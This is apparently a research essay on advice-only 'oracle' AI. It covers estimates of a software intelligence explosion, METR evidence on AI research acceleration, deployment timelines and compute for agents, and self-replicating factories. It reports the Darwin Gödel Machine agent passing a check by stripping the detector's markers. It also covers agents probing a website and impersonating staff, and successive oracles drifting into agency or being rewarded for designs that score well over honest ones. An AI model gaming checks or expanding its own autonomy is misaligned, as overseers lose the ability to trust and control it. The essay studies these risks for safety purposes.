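| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 5.3 months | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |
| 2 | 4.2 months | 8 days | 1.7 years |

The best-known estimate of r comes from the research organisation Forethought. Its *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* summarises work by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, who compared how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers has grown. Software probably improved faster, so r is probably above 1. In a later model of the same loop, Forethought used a central value of about 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. It estimated about a 60% chance that fully automating AI research would produce more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten.

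The range for r extends so far on both sides of 1 that it can't settle much, partly because it's hard to decide what counts as research input. According to Genewein and colleagues, algorithms have become about three times as efficient each year, or 1.6 doublings. If the number of researchers doubled each year, r would be 1.6. But researchers also had far more computing power for their experiments, and the computing used in the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. If research input includes both people and computing and grew threefold a year, r is 1. If it grew fourfold, r is 0.8. A loop with fixed computing power would lack the growth in computing that contributed to past progress, so an estimate that counts only researchers is probably too high.

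The equation also leaves out the people who build each generation. An oracle that is twice as efficient may propose twice as many experiments, but the engineers still run them at the same speed. Once they have a backlog, new proposals help only if they are better than the ones already waiting. An r above 1 is therefore a warning about what could happen if the holder let the AI do the engineering as well. While people do the engineering, r mainly indicates how large the gain per cycle might be.

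### What else could slow the loop

Genewein and colleagues expect most growth of this kind to follow an S-shaped curve, because natural systems reach limits long before growth becomes infinite. They say nobody knows where those limits lie for AI research, which AI has only begun to automate.

Several possible bottlenecks concern computing power. By one estimate, the effective supply grows about tenfold a year, because hardware gives 1.5 times as much computing per dollar, investment grows 2.5-fold, and algorithms become three times as efficient. An oracle could help most directly with the algorithms. Investment growth depends on lenders and profits, and may not last. More advanced models may also cost much more to run, and companies may need their computers to serve customers or generate training data. If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective computing as the last,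 tenfold growth allows only one step a year.

Good training data may run out too. Genewein and colleagues think developers could replace it with data that AI systems generate by interacting with simulations and the real world. A lineage of oracles can use simulations, but it has to rely on people for real-world experience. The present approach to AI might also reach its limits by the end of the decade, in which case further progress would require a new idea. An oracle might supply that idea, but people would have to build and train the unfamiliar system, probably without much of the experience that makes today's training runs go smoothly.

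Forethought examines two obstacles that matter even more when people do the building. Fixed computing power limits how many experiments can run at once, and training each generation could take months. It responds that better algorithms have reduced the computation needed for both experiments and training runs in the past, so both could keep getting faster. But some methods show their value only in very large models. If those methods matter most, researchers can't find them with small, quick experiments, however good the oracle's suggestions are.

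### The evidence from AI companies

The strongest evidence that the loop has started comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this horizon has been doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

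Models do worse where success is hard to score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when models designed evaluations, METR staff judged none of them useful. It also reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The article retells MIT Technology Review's coverage, so its account of the evaluations may be harsher than METR's own. Still, choosing what to measure and judging an argument are much closer to an oracle's part of the cycle than writing fast code is. Kinniment and colleagues did find improvement on the hard-to-score tasks.

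Time horizons are also hard to translate into speed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its tasks are cleaner than most real work, and that its human times are closer to those of a new contractor than to those of someone who knows the project. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AIs hardly rose between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases, so equal doublings on METR's chart needn't represent equal progress.

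Companies' records of their own work show shorter horizons. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart overstate the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents complete 80% of the time by a factor of 33, and Google's by a factor of 41. These comparisons make forecasts of explosive progress look less reliable, but the estimated success rate on two-to-four-hour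 tasks still doubled in seven months.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also examined the pace of progress itself, using internal data and staff interviews. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), AI abilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the acceleration, and METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Outsiders can't check that last finding because Anthropic redacted the bottleneck analysis, along with most of the evidence METR found most informative.

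Davidson, whose work with Eth put r above 1, updated his views in response in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He splits the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. He now thinks the first link is much stronger than he had believed. A doubled pace also rules out the view that extra labour is useless without extra computing power. But computing power could become the bottleneck later, and he concludes that the loop "could go either way". He expects full automation to make progress two to three times as fast even without an explosion, and he thinks society can't handle that pace.

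Nearly all of this concerns agents. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's AI has reached the level of a "research intern" that carries out well-defined tasks, while people set priorities, judge ideas and decide whether to scale up. That is almost the reverse of an oracle lineage, in which the AI would supply the ideas and people would do the intern's work. OpenAI's agents do well at monitoring training runs, a job that the advice-only restriction reserves for people.

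Anthropic's history is a rough comparison. From 2023 to 2025, its staff used chatbots to write short pieces of code and copied the output into text editors, much as an oracle's engineers would. Agents then began to edit code themselves, and now they run it and delegate hours of work to other agents. METR's baseline period falls mostly in the years when staff copied code by hand, and the doubled pace came after agents took over that step. Models also improved during this time, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from letting them act. It suggests that advice alone, at least from models of that quality, hadn't produced anything like an explosion.

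Anthropic's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025, but Thomas Kwa of METR argues that research has sped up much less, because the rest of the work slows it down. By Amdahl's law, if an engineer spends half the time on code and every project needs the same mix of coding and other work, instant coding can only double the engineer's output. Much of the extra code must then be work that nobody would have bothered with when coding took more effort. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions, but the same limit applies more strongly to an oracle, because its engineers would have more left to do.

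### A program that rewrites itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine runs the whole cycle on a small scale without people. Jenny Zhang and colleagues, including the three researchers behind Meta Agent Search, described it in 2025. It is named after Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are rarely possible in practice, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

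The program starts with an archive that holds one simple coding agent. In each round:

1. It picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants.
2. That agent reads a record of tasks it failed and proposes a change to its own code.
3. The agent makes the change, which produces a new agent.
4. The new agent attempts a set of programming tasks.
5. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive with its score.

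After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of a set of real software problems, up from 20% for the first agent. On a second test, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had improved their own tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to produce several solutions and choose among them. When the original agent made all the changes instead, progress levelled off sooner, which is evidence that better agents were also better at improving agents.

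But the program rewrote only the scaffold around the underlying language model, so it skipped the training stage, and the model limited its gains. People with an oracle could follow the same procedure by hand, since 80 proposed changes are few enough for engineers to install. Even fully automated, a single run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000, mostly because of the testing.

Zhang and colleagues asked the program to stop its agents from falsely claiming to have used tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the researchers' detector relied on, despite instructions not to. The researchers noticed because they could read the change. The same fault would be harder to find in a successor's trained parameters.

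### A new check for every generation

Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom argued in 2012 that people would have to check the safety of each generation separately. An oracle's good record is evidence about the training that produced it, but its successor would come from different training. Applying the theorem that Bengio, Richardson and colleagues proved in 2026 would also require new numbers for each training recipe.

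Small risks also add up across generations. In the earlier example, an agent that passed its tests still had a 1.1% chance of being flawed. If every generation carries that risk independently, the chance that at least one is flawed is about 10% over ten generations and about 20% over twenty. In practice the risks won't be independent, since a flawed oracle may pass its flaws on to the successors it designs.

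Meanwhile, the check becomes the most tempting stage to cut. It takes 2 months out of 12 when people do everything, but 2 out of 3 once design, implementation and training are all fast, so a company that skipped it then would triple its pace. Yet testing may need to take longer with each generation, because a more capable system can give answers that are harder to verify. The previous oracle can help question the new one, provided the previous one was itself properly checked.

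A series of oracles, each designing the next, could also drift into agency through gradual upgrades like those Sotala described. Suppose the engineers ask each generation how to speed up the next cycle. The first might suggest letting its successor run code in a sealed test environment so that it can correct its own mistakes. The next generation recommends adding a memory that lasts between questions, because it keeps repeating failed experiments. Its successor schedules the experiments, and the one after that starts the training runs. Each change saves a few weeks, and after four generations the "oracle" can act on its own and has a lasting record of its goals.

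The way the company scores designs could also give the oracle a goal. The natural measure of a design is how well the finished successor performs. If the company trains its oracle on that measure, it rewards answers for their effects on the world, which Bengio and colleagues want training never to do. This gives the oracle an incentive to propose designs that score well over designs it can honestly recommend. To prevent this, the company could use the results to choose which designs to keep, but not to train the oracle.

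A careful holder would fix the rules before asking the first question and apply them to every generation: the oracle outputs only text, keeps no memory between questions, and is never scored in training on what happens after it answers. The holder would then ask for the best successor that obeys these rules. This might be a slower way to improve than the alternatives, and with rivals competing, the holder would face pressure to relax a rule in every cycle.

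### Measurements that would help

Surveys of staff won't settle how fast the loop could run. In a review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) objected that the report's survey of model use had too small a sample and too coarse questions to reveal much about the overall risk. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes publishing how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee the company's agents and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would be more useful for judging oracles if they separated AI that suggests a change from AI that carries it out. Companies could also publish how many months each generation spends in design, implementation, training and testing. The 5, 2, 3 and 2 months in the example are invented, and a company where design takes only a fifth of the cycle could speed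 up that cycle by at most a factor of 1.25 with instant answers.

A controlled trial could directly measure how much it slows development to have people do the building. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to make a training script run faster, each with a randomly assigned AI model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what others achieved in eight with the older Claude Opus 4.6, a speed-up of 1.8. METR could add a group that has Fable 5 as a text-only adviser and must type in every command. If that group needed 5 hours, people building successors from an oracle's designs would be almost as fast as agents on this kind of work, whereas a result of 20 hours would mean that relying on people slowed it substantially.

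To measure r, researchers would have to hold computing power fixed, double the total amount of AI research on a problem, and see whether efficiency more than doubles. They would need to repeat this for several doublings, because an r that starts at 1.2 could easily fall below 1 once the easy improvements run out. They should also test the winning methods in full-size models, because some gains found by Anthropic's automated researchers disappeared at that scale.

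## How soon designed software and designed machines could be used

An oracle can finish a design in minutes, but its holder gains nothing from the design until someone has built, tested and installed it. This can take an afternoon for software. A new machine usually takes more than a year, even when its builders hurry.

### Two requests on the same Monday

Suppose a defence ministry asks its oracle for two designs one Monday morning. One is for an agent that repairs security flaws in the ministry's software, using computers and a model the ministry already has. The other is for a new military drone. The oracle answers both within the hour. A fast but realistic schedule, counted from that Monday, might be:

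| Stage | Agent | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| Code or blueprint | Monday afternoon | First week |
| Parts | Nothing to buy | Months 1 to 4 |
| Prototype | Monday evening | First flight in month 5 or 6 |
| Test | Two days to two weeks | Months 6 to 18 |
| Production | Minutes, to copy the files | Hundreds by the end of year 2 |
| Deployment | Week 1 to week 3 | First few in month 18 |

The agent's times are close to BabyAGI's, about three hours, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's, about two weeks. Larger software jobs can go just as quickly. Genewein and colleagues mention that an AI translated Bun, a program of 500,000 lines, into another programming language in under two weeks.

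The times given for the drone come from two aircraft that reached service unusually fast. Britain ordered the Mustang fighter from North American Aviation in May 1940. The company finished the airframe in 102 days, waited about three weeks for the engine and flew the aircraft in October. British pilots first flew it in combat in May 1942, and by that summer North American had built about 600. General Atomics won the contract for the Predator drone in January 1994 and flew it that July, and the US military sent it to the Balkans a year later. The Predator was developed from an earlier drone, which saved time. Global Hawk, a larger reconnaissance drone, first flew almost three years after its 1995 contract and didn't enter operational use until late 2001.

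These times include design, so an oracle would shorten them, but perhaps not by much. In January 2020, scientists at Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health settled the design of a Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The first volunteer received it in March, and US regulators authorised it on 18 December, about 340 days after the genome was published. Trials took up much of that time, because they couldn't finish until enough volunteers had caught the disease.

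Drones have a similar problem. To be 95% sure that a drone crashes less than once in 1,000 flying hours, engineers need about 3,000 hours without a crash. A single prototype flying eight hours a day would take just over a year, and ten prototypes would take 38 days. The oracle can recommend building ten, but people must build and fly them. The ministry can run 1,000 copies of its software agent in simulation and complete a total of 3,000 hours of work in three hours, although the simulated network may lack the fault that causes trouble in the real one.

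Some machines arrive much sooner than the Predator did. Ukraine's armed forces received more than a million drones in 2024, mostly small ones that manufacturers could assemble largely from commercial parts. By contrast, the US Replicator programme began in August 2023 with the aim of fielding thousands of drones within two years, but had delivered only hundreds by its deadline. A holder who wants a machine quickly should therefore ask for one that uses existing parts and factories. Software that flies drones the ministry already owns would be quicker still. It would follow the agent's schedule, plus some time for flight tests.

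*AI in 2030*, by the research group Epoch AI, forecasts that the physical parts of scientific research will probably have advanced proportionally less by 2030 than the digital parts, and that this would create strong incentives to speed up the physical work. Automated factories might speed up some of it, but people would have to build the first one at ordinary speed.

### An agent that needs its own training run

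The agent's schedule assumes that a scaffold is enough. If the ministry can't send its model automated questions, or wants an agent more capable than any model it can use this way, it has to train one. The time this takes is

training time = C / (n × s × u),

where C is the number of operations in the training run, n the number of chips, s the peak speed of each chip and u the fraction of that speed the run achieves. In early 2026, Epoch AI put the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. An H100, for years Nvidia's standard AI chip, performs about 10^15 operations a second. If the run achieves 40% of that, 10,000 H100s would need four years, 100,000 would need five months and 700,000 would need three weeks.

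Few holders have that many chips. A data centre with the computing power of 700,000 H100s costs about $35 billion. The world's total AI computing power had passed the equivalent of 15 million H100s by January 2026, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. A holder who had to build a site first would need more time. In 2024, xAI took 122 days to get 100,000 H100s running in an existing, empty factory building in Memphis.

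If the oracle found a training recipe that needed a tenth of the computing, the holder with 100,000 chips could finish in two weeks. But an agent at the frontier may need much more computing than Grok 4 did, since the largest training runs keep growing. People also need time to test and adjust a newly trained model. For example, OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023.

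A holder who has the oracle's parameters can start from those. By Barak's figure, making a chatbot takes 0.1% of the total computing, which for a predictor the size of Grok 4 would be about a day and a half on 10,000 H100s. If making a capable agent took 10%, it would take five months on the same chips, or two weeks on 100,000. A rule that protects the oracle's parameters could therefore add months or years to a conversion, depending on how many chips the holder has.

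### How many copies a stock of chips could run

Once one agent works, the holder can copy it in minutes, and the number of copies then depends mainly on chips:

copies = chips × share of chips available × agents per chip.

Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper* gives Nvidia's results for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each GB300, a recent chip, served 57.5 agents at once, while each older H200 served 1.4. According to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), testers get figures like these by replaying recorded sessions of coding agents and counting how many agents a system can serve while meeting speed targets.

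A larger model needs more hardware for each copy. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the AI chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 1.9 billion agents on DeepSeek V4 Pro but only 30 to 60 million on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Each copy of Fable 5 takes 32 to 63 times as much hardware as a copy of DeepSeek V4 Pro, and a GB300 can run roughly one or two copies of Fable 5. A superintelligent oracle might need even more, so the last column below assumes ten times as much hardware per copy as Fable 5. All the figures assume the chips do nothing else.

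| GB300 chips | Copies, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Copies, Claude Fable 5 | Copies, model ten times as demanding as Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 57,500 | 900–1,800 | 90–180 |
| 100,000 | 5.75 million | 90,000–180,000 | 9,000–18,000 |
| 1.5 million | 86 million | 1.4–2.7 million | 140,000–270,000 |

Nvidia had sold about 1.5 million GB300s by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026).

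An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, or 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour job. The ministry could therefore get as many working hours from 100,000 chips running Fable 5 as from about 380,000 to 760,000 full-time staff. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) make the same conversion for all the leading-model agents that chips from 2025 to 2027 could run. They get the equivalent of 140 million to 700 million full-time workers, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. They based their chip count on shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component in shortest supply, and warn that slow data-centre construction could delay the chips' use.

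The number of agents per chip is uncertain. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips could produce 500 million tokens (short pieces of text, often words or parts of words) a second on long tasks with another open model, Kimi K2.6. At 35 tokens a second for each agent, that is 14 million agents, or about 4 per chip instead of 57.5. Part of the gap is probably due to Epoch AI's assumption that the chips process the whole input afresh for every request. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents mostly reread text they have already seen. Chips can store the results of processing that text and reuse them.

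Copies can also think faster than people. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company could run about a million superintelligent copies at 50 times human speed on 6% of its computing power. Together they would have as much thinking time as 50 million copies at human speed, but they wouldn't necessarily achieve 50 million times as much as one such copy. In a report summarised on Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Phil Trammell argues that even millions of automated researchers may be limited by how well they can divide up their work and combine the results. The ministry might need only 50 of the 90,000 copies to repair its network.

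### What has slowed agents down so far

Agents have spread quickly among people who already had computers and suitable models. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) traces the rapid growth to November 2025, when Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code took off. By August 2026, agents accounted for most of the work AI companies' models did for users. In April, OpenAI's business customers had begun spending more on agents than on ChatGPT. Downing reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens on OpenRouter, a service that connects users to many companies' models, while people used 1.4 trillion. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed American adults, published in August, one in five said AI now did work they had once given to a coworker or contractor.

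A shortage of computing power may slow this growth. Epoch AI estimated in May that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while the capacity to produce them was growing only 3.4-fold. More recently, Epoch AI's *AI chips* put growth in the capacity to run agents at 4.6-fold over a year. If the shortage continues, people who want the best models will have to pay more, and others will have to use smaller ones.

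Agents are also not reliable enough for many jobs. In November 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, according to its *Our latest work*. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two strongest models on its index of AI capabilities. The investor Tunguz writes that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's coding agents completed successfully. An organisation that needs somebody on hand for each long task can't use 90,000 agents, even if it can afford the chips.

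An agent also needs accounts, permissions and connections to other software. The consultancy EY (2026) reports that large business platforms have opened their core systems to other companies' agents, which makes these easier to arrange. EY also advises companies to set spending limits, install kill switches and name a person responsible for each agent's costs. Security is another reason for caution. In October 2026, agents in another company's safety evaluation probed Epoch AI's website for weaknesses and impersonated its staff, though they didn't reach any private data.

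A determined holder can avoid many of these delays. The ministry has its own chips and can give an agent access to its own network without asking anyone. It might also accept an agent that fails half the time, if the failures do little damage and can be undone. The pace at which ordinary companies adopt agents is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a government would convert an oracle in an emergency.

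### Who would have time to react

The time rivals and regulators have to react runs from when they find out about a system to when it is first used. A rival that learns of the drone at its first flight, in month six, has about a year before the first few drones enter service. If it learns of the agent three weeks after the request, the agent is already running.

If an agent needs only a scaffold, controls have to be in place before anyone asks for the design. They might include limits on automated questions, or a rule that a second person must approve any connection between the oracle and other software. Once the agent is running, outsiders can respond only to what it does. A rival with its own oracle might still respond within hours if the remedy is also software, such as a security patch.

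Retraining the oracle could take anything from two days to several months. The holder's own engineers are the most likely to notice, and they may have only a few days to refuse or report it. Training a new model from scratch usually gives outsiders more time, and its electricity use can reveal it. By Nvidia's figures, 100,000 GB300s draw about 94 megawatts, enough for a small city. According to Epoch AI, about 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and 10% to China, so those two governments could monitor most of it. That would reassure everyone else less if one of those governments held the oracle.

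New machines generally leave the most time to respond, but a holder may not need many of them. The US military was using a few Predators over the Balkans about two years before it approved full production. The time it takes to build new machines also gives no protection against new software for existing ones. To guard against that, regulators would have to watch who can update the software as well as who is building factories.

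The cost of running agents now limits how many holders could use them on a large scale, but this limit may not last. Genewein and colleagues calculate that better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold rate, work that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. The prices companies charge for a given level of performance have recently fallen even faster, 5- to 13-fold a year. At the top rate, the cost would reach $250,000 in a little over three years. The newest agents could stay expensive, because more advanced models may need more computing. Even so, regulators who have a few holders to watch today might have thousands by the early 2030s.

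Better records would narrow these estimates considerably. AI companies could publish how many copies of their leading models each type of chip can run, because outside estimates for Fable 5 still differ by a factor of two. They could also log the time from a request for an agent to its first unsupervised action, and how much of that time was spent waiting for code, permissions and tests. For physical programmes, the public dates are usually those of the contract, the first flight and entry into service. These dates don't separate the time engineers spent designing from the time they spent waiting for parts, so they don't show how much of the Predator's first six months an oracle would have saved.

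## Whether self-replicating factories could replace human workers

A given number of workers can build only so many machines in a year, however good the oracle's designs are. To escape this limit, the oracle's holder can ask for designs for machines that build more machines. If 1,000 robots can make another 1,000, and those 2,000 can make 2,000 more, human labour eventually stops limiting what the holder can build. The robots would need software to direct them from minute to minute, so this route always involves some kind of agent.

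### From von Neumann's automaton to a factory on the Moon

In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann worked out how a machine could reproduce itself. Such a machine seems to need a complete description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on forever. Von Neumann avoided this by using one description, stored on a tape, in two ways:

1. A constructor reads the tape and builds whatever it describes.
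2. A copier duplicates the tape without interpreting it.
3. A controller runs the constructor, then the copier, and puts the new tape into the new machine.

If the tape describes the constructor, copier and controller, the machine builds a complete copy of itself, including the tape. Living cells also use DNA both as instructions to follow and as data to copy, though biologists didn't yet know this when von Neumann lectured on the subject in 1948.

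Von Neumann first imagined a self-reproducing machine that built copies of itself from a stock of ready-made parts. He later replaced this with a model on a grid of cells that change state according to fixed rules. Neither version includes mining, smelting or machining, so his work shows that self-reproduction is logically possible but not that a factory could make its own parts.

In the summer of 1980, NASA brought a team together at the University of Santa Clara to work on the practical problem. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) published the team's plans, including one for a self-replicating factory on the Moon. The chapter on the factory, *Replicating systems concepts*, proposes a remotely controlled plant that could make many products and copy itself, and whose copies could do the same. A seed factory of about 100 tonnes would make its first copy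 in roughly a year, mostly from lunar soil. The team expected Earth to keep sending light but hard-to-make parts, such as electronics and precision bearings, which it called "vitamin parts". Later modelling suggested that as little as 12 tonnes of starting equipment might be enough if people operated it remotely at first and improved it over about 20 years.

### Closure

Closure is the share of its own parts that a system can make. *Are self replicating machines feasible* counts a factory as 100% closed only if it makes all its components and all the tools needed to make them. The factory must also achieve closure in energy and information. An oracle could supply most of the information, but its holder would still have to find the materials and energy.

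RepRap, a 3D printer that the engineer Adrian Bowyer designed to copy itself, falls far short of this standard. An early version could print about half of its own parts, not counting nuts and bolts. Its owner had to buy the motors, electronics and metal rods and assemble the printer by hand.

A percentage can also mislead. If a 60-kilogram robot contains one kilogram of chips and its factory makes everything else, closure is above 98% by mass, but the robots still can't work without imported chips. The factory may also rely on lathes and furnaces that it can't make. A list of what the factory must still import is therefore more useful than a single percentage.

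### Exponential growth and its limits

With full closure and enough materials, the number of robots after time t is

N(t) = N0 × 2^(t/d),

where N0 is the number at the start and d is the doubling time. To go from 1,000 robots to a billion, a holder needs a millionfold increase, or about 20 doublings. That takes 20 years at one doubling a year and 20 months at one a month. Halfway through, there are only about a million robots. A holder who could buy a million at the start would save half the time, and one who could start with only 500 would need just one extra doubling.

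Now suppose the factories make everything except the chips, and the holder can import enough for K robots a year. The robots double until they need more chips than this. From that time, t1, when there are N1 robots, growth is linear:

N(t) = N1 + K × (t − t1).

If K is 100,000 and the doubling time is one year, there are 128,000 robots after seven years. They could build another 128,000 in the eighth year, but they have chips for only 100,000 that year and every year after. After 20 years the holder has about 1.4 million robots instead of a billion. Saving unused chips from the early years would raise the total to about 2 million at most. Building a billion robots at 100,000 a year would take about 10,000 years.

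Making more of the parts other than chips wouldn't help. An oracle could design a robot that needs a tenth as many chips, which would allow about 11 million robots after 20 years, but growth would still end up linear. To keep the number of robots doubling, the holder has to make chips too, or find a supplier whose output also keeps doubling.

### The industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion*, a research note published by Forethought, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) estimate how fast such growth could be. They call the note rough and are not very confident in its conclusions. They expect three stages.

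In the first stage, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones so that the AI can advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make individual workers about twice as productive, that better management could make firms about three times as productive, and that twice as many people might do manual work once AI had taken over office jobs. Together, these changes would produce a one-time increase in physical output of about tenfold. The estimate for firms comes from comparing average firms with the best ones, and some of the best firms' advantage is probably in equipment, which advice can't provide.

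This stage is the most relevant to an oracle because it requires no robots and, in principle, no agent. Whoever controls the oracle could get much of the tenfold gain from its answers alone. But people who follow its instructions all day would provide little real oversight, as with Sotala's corporate adviser.

In the second stage, robots take over the physical work, including making more robots. Davidson and Hadshar imagine a network of factories that can reproduce as a whole because its machines make parts for other machines, though they don't expect any single robot to copy itself. In the third stage, nanotechnology, very small machines assemble products. They expect smaller machines to reproduce faster, just as bacteria reproduce faster than larger organisms.

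They estimate the doubling time at the start of the second stage in two ways. The first compares the value of what factories produce with their cost. American manufacturers add value each year equal to about half the value of their buildings and equipment, so if all of it went into new factories, the stock would double in about two years. Human labour accounts for about half the cost, but automated factories could run day and night, which should more than make up for leaving it out. Better management by AI might then cut the doubling time by a factor of two to four, to about a year or less.

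The second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But a robot's price is based on its maker spreading the cost of a factory over many years, and building factories quickly costs more. Correcting for these factors raises the estimate to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour lowers it to about one.

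The note is inconsistent about the doubling time, giving around a year in its main text but "a few years" at the end of an appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to speed up as manufacturers gain experience. They estimate from the history of other industries that the number of robots will double one to five times before robots cost half as much and the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, the number of robots would grow from 1,000 to a billion in about 6 years, instead of 20 at a constant rate. It would take about six and a half years if no doubling could take less than six weeks, which is roughly how quickly a rat population can double in good conditions. Davidson and Hadshar think doublings could eventually take days or weeks.

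### A whole economy that reproduces itself

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, estimates the growth rate from records of what industries buy from each other. Binder (2026), in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, uses tables that divide the American economy into 398 sectors and asks how fast they could all grow if robots and AI replaced every worker. The method also comes from von Neumann. If x lists the output of each industry, then

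x = Ax + Dx + gBx,

where A gives the materials used per dollar of output, D the replacement of worn-out equipment, B the equipment needed, and g the growth rate.

A simple example is an economy with a single product that serves as both material and equipment. Producing a dollar of output a year requires a dollar of equipment, uses up 30 cents of material, and wears out 10 cents of the equipment. If the remaining 60 cents goes into new equipment, the economy's growth rate, g, is 0.6 a year, and it doubles in ln 2 / g, or about 14 months.

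Binder's results are close to this for factories that run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance. Each row below keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 0.85 | 10 months |
| Robots and chips have to be built | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Mining and energy cost more | 0.70 | 12 months |
| New equipment waits 1 month and new buildings 6 months before use | 0.59 | 14 months |
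| People consume part of the output | 0.32 | 26 months |

The third part of the series estimates a doubling time of four to eight months, before accounting for consumption, if manufacturers adapt their methods to cheap robot labour.

These rates apply only after the economy has shifted towards heavy industry. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder expects the shift to take several years. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while the number of robots would rise from almost none to tens of millions within a few years.

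Binder also assumes a closed economy that makes everything it needs. This is a big assumption even for the United States, and it can't hold for a company or small country. Most holders of an oracle would start with much lower closure than the tables imply.

### Labour, permits, energy and chips

In the early years, an oracle's holder would need more skilled workers, not fewer. Binder expects investors to bid up machinery prices and construction wages, and thinks factories might employ more people during the boom. An oracle could guide novices through some of the work, but they would probably make more mistakes and cause more delays than experienced workers.

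Binder argues that if robots can't learn one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 can move to it, and output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. This works only if people can switch jobs easily, and a thousand former warehouse workers can't replace ten engineers who know how to install chip-making equipment.

Permits could be harder to overcome. American power plants that opened in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection about five years earlier. If industry doubles every year and approval takes five years, companies must apply today for 32 times the capacity they now have. Binder replies that an automated economy could be built almost anywhere, and that places with looser rules would collect the profits. A government that has an oracle can also exempt itself from its own rules. Permits therefore seriously limit companies in democracies but do little to constrain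 a determined state.

Energy limits would slow growth but probably not stop it. Binder calculates that making the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the world's oil reserves. An electric economy could avoid this, but with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, its growth rate would be 0.45 a year, compared with 0.79 for the present mix of fuels at today's costs. In the discussion of Binder's series, a reader objected that four hours of storage is far too little for reliable power. Binder agreed and added that batteries can be expensive, so the solar figure is too optimistic.

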